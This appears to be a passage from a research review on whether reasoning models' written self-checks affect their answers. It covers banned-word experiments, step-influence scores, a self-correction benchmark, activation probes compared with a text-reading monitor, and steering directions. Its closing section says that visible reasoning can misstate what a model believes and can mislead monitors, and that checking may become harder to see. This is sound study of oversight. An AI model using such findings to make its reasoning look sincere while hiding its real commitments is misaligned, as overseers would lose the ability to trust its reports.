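| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
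| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The ban made little difference to accuracy on AIME. AIME has 30 problems a year, and each model attempted them five times, so a change of two points is three responses out of 150. The larger gains on AMC may come partly from the 32,768-token limit, because responses that reached it counted as wrong and shorter responses reach it less often.

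These models evidently don't need the usual words to check their work. In one example with those words banned, Qwen3-32B still identified one of its solutions as invalid and tested the other in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. Because the ban didn't stop the checks, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the models need them.

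Reasoning models need much of their written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt to make QwQ skip its reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, though a tighter token limit probably contributed.

The ban hurt some other models more. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual benchmark. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that such distilled models depend on the banned words, while models trained with reinforcement learning don't. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and were compared with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so size could also explain the difference.

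In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then appended "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30.

Later work found this method unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that accuracy sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. On most problems the models repeated earlier answers, and on some they switched back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) applied the method to a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with reinforcement learning under a fixed token budget. The model wrote more, but the extra tokens didn't restore the usual rise in accuracy with longer reasoning.

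### Measuring the effect of single steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affects its answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step s to make a faulty copy s′, stopped the reasoning right after it, and made the model answer at once. They recorded P, the probability that the model then gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. They did this with the earlier steps C intact, and again with a version C′ in which they had altered the numbers in all the earlier steps. The step's score is

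½ (|P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)|).

The second comparison accounts for steps that repeat an earlier result. Suppose a model has derived its answer and then checks it another way. Spoiling the check might lower P only from 0.95 to 0.94 if the earlier steps are intact, but a sound check might raise P from 0.30 to 0.70 if they are spoiled. The score would be 0.205, so the check counts as influential even though the model didn't strictly need it.

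Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result by repeating the derivation. Corrupting the numbers in the check had almost no effect on the answer.

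Removing steps gave further evidence that the score measures something real. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. A smaller Nemotron model, fine-tuned on 300 solutions shortened this way, still scored 88% on MATH while its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a reduction of 66%, but it is a reduction of one third.)

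Still, a low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step. A model that notices the altered number and disregards it will give the same answer as before, so a step can look decorative because the model read it carefully. Early steps may also score low because the model can't answer yet, whatever numbers they contain. And because the model has to answer immediately, the score misses any effect a step would have had on later reasoning. A "wait" that leads to better reasoning could score zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer, so their percentages are probably better read as upper estimates of how much reasoning is useless.

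The paper's most direct evidence about checking comes from cases where the earlier steps were wrong but the check was right. Models sometimes followed the wrong steps anyway and gave a wrong answer, so writing a correct check doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

### Planting the same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own text. Tsui put the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, where the text states that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected the user but ended its own response without correcting the error.

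The test has 286 trivial errors, 1,313 errors planted in GSM8K solutions and 448 errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's response) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0% means the model corrects errors equally well in both places, and 100% means it never recovers from the error in its own response. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, so they had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they didn't fix.

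Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows accuracy when the error was in the model's own response, averaged over the three sets of errors. For Qwen3, the two versions are the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model without reasoning | Normal | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
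| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These gains are far larger than those from adding "Wait" to a reasoning model's finished work, probably in part because the models here had not yet reconsidered at all. A chat model usually stops after stating an answer, and "Wait" makes it continue. When the error is in the user's message, the model always has to write a new response, so part of the blind spot may come from stopping too soon rather than from failing to recognise the error. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Kou and colleagues' injected-error test avoids this gap by including error-free copies.

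Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned from reasoning traces without reinforcement learning of its own, and its blind spot ranged from −5% to 11% across the three sets. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces, nearly all from outside mathematics, the model's blind spot on the GSM8K errors fell from 97% to 35%.

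Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, at least half of the examples contain no correction markers, while a typical example contains 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. The fine-tuning result supports this explanation, though fine-tuning on the traces also trains a model to reason longer before stopping.

A model can have a small blind spot and still fail to correct most errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of only 0.5% on real errors made by language models, but it recovered from just under half of them in either position.

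The effect is also much smaller for a model's own mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as text from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to fix at least that many, and possibly more, but the result suggests that most of their uncorrected mistakes were hard for them to recognise, whether in their own text or a user's.

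### Estimating what a model believes as it writes

As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. If a probe can predict the model's final answer from the activations during the first few steps of reasoning, those activations already contain information about that answer.

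In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. Each probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far, because probes that read only one token did little better than chance. They compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. In the other, they gave the text so far to Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, and asked it whether the model had committed to an answer.

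The results depended strongly on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could predict the model's choice from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the two rose at about the same rate, as expected if the written steps produce the answer.

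| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one MMLU response, R1's probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's estimate didn't change. In another response, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2. When it wrote about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

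The early predictions don't prove that the later reasoning was useless, because a model can lean strongly towards an answer and still change it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU, they used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so the remaining reasoning mattered in a small share of cases. The monitor was also told to name an answer only if the text indicated one, which delays its predictions even when a model is reasoning openly.

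They also had the monitor mark turning points, steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They called a response confident if the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Of 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this standard. Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in confident responses and 4.5% in the others.

This is evidence that written reconsideration is related to the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift a lot. Turning points were still nearly half as common in responses where the probe detected no serious doubt. Harder questions could also cause both lower confidence and more reconsideration, without either affecting the other.

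The timing within responses would be better evidence, but the results are mixed. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's estimate as at other times. This suggests that R1 was writing about a change that had already happened. There was no such pattern on GPQA. In gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before the shifts, as they would if writing them helped change the model's answer. These patterns varied considerably with the length of the window and the minimum size of shift counted, so we can't tell from them which comes first.

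Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, measured uncertainty more simply, using word probabilities. In distilled R1 models, reflective sentences tended to have lower average probability than other sentences. But low probability can reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than about the answer, so this is weaker evidence than the probes provide.

### Steering reflection from inside

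If activations contain a signal for reflection, changing that signal should change the model's behaviour. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected activations from tokens just before "wait" and from the same kinds of token where no reflection followed. They averaged each group and subtracted the second average from the first to get a reflection direction. Adding this direction to the activations while a model writes makes it reflect more, and subtracting it makes it reflect less.

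More reflection raised accuracy by up to 12% on the benchmarks tested, and less reflection shortened responses by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Before a model writes "wait", its activations must differ in some way that makes the word likely, so finding a direction for that difference isn't evidence that the model has noticed an error. The accuracy gain is better evidence that reflecting helps, but ruling out an effect of the extra tokens would require a comparison with other reasoning of the same length.

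Writing a check and using it may involve different signals. Zhao and colleagues found a direction separating high-scoring steps from decorative ones, and adding it to a step made models pay more attention to that step. When a model had ignored its own correct check, this recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. But that figure comes from the best layer, and picking the best layer can make even random directions look effective. In a related test of making models disregard a spoiled step, random directions succeeded in 21% to 77% of cases at their best layer.

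Tsui found another direction in the activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own response. Moving the activations towards the user-error side made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own text, while random directions generally didn't. Appending "Wait" also increased corrections, but it hardly moved the activations along this direction. So there seem to be at least two ways to get a model to act on an error it could already recognise.

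### Why the findings differ

Problem difficulty explains part of the conflict. A large model may be able to answer a factual question before it writes anything, so the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. On a harder problem, the answer depends on intermediate results recorded in the text. Many MATH problems are now easy for strong models, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found so many decorative steps there.

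Difficulty is relative to the model, though. In the R1 family, probes predicted the final answer to MMLU questions later in smaller models than in the largest one. Models of similar ability also differ. On GPQA, the gap between probe and monitor was much larger for gpt-oss-120b than for R1, so a finding about one model's reasoning may not hold for another.

The tests also measure different things. Banning "wait" tests whether the model needs that word, and spoiling one step tests whether that step affects an immediate answer. Neither tests whether reflection as a whole matters. If a model checks a result three times and any one check would catch an error, removing one check changes nothing, but removing all three could leave the error uncorrected. So most single steps in long solutions to hard problems may have little effect even when the model needs the reasoning. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B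 on AIME, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

The comparison suggested earlier for R1-Zero would measure the overall effect of reflection. It compares the model's answer when it answers at once with its answer when it continues from the same point.

### What a visible check tells an overseer

Developers and safety researchers read models' reasoning to find mistakes and signs of misconduct. They may mistake "let me verify this" followed by a correct calculation for proof that the model tested its answer and would have changed it if the test had failed. The model may already have assigned that answer a very high probability, or the check may have had no effect on the answer.

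A single turning point in one of R1's responses is only weak evidence that the probe detected doubt in that response. The probe detected some doubt in 307 of the 522 responses, so the chance for any given response is 59%. If all responses had the same number of steps, finding a turning point at a randomly chosen step would raise that chance only to 76%.

Boppana and colleagues relate the problem to training, where rewards for right answers encourage reasoning that is relevant and mostly accurate, but not reasoning that is brief or shows when the model has settled on an answer. A monitor that treats the text as a sincere attempt to inform the reader will sometimes misjudge what the model believes.

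Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it, as R1's results on GPQA suggest. Even then, a particular check within the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. An overseer who needs to know that a calculation is right should repeat it independently.

An overseer can test whether a model's checks work in general by injecting errors, as Kou and colleagues did, but the catch rate will probably overstate how often the model catches its own mistakes. Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another agent as outside input. Based on his figures for real mistakes, showing a model its own work as if it were a user's text would catch roughly 5% to 10% of the errors it had missed. It is unknown how many right answers the model would wrongly reject.

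Probes could reveal commitments that don't appear in the text, but they require access to the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a choice among four options, which is much simpler than judging whether a model honestly checked a long piece of work.

A lack of visible checking is also weak evidence that a model isn't checking its work. Qwen3-32B kept testing its solutions even when it could no longer write "wait" or "check". If a developer trains a model to save tokens by avoiding these words, the model may keep checking in ways that are harder for a reader to find.
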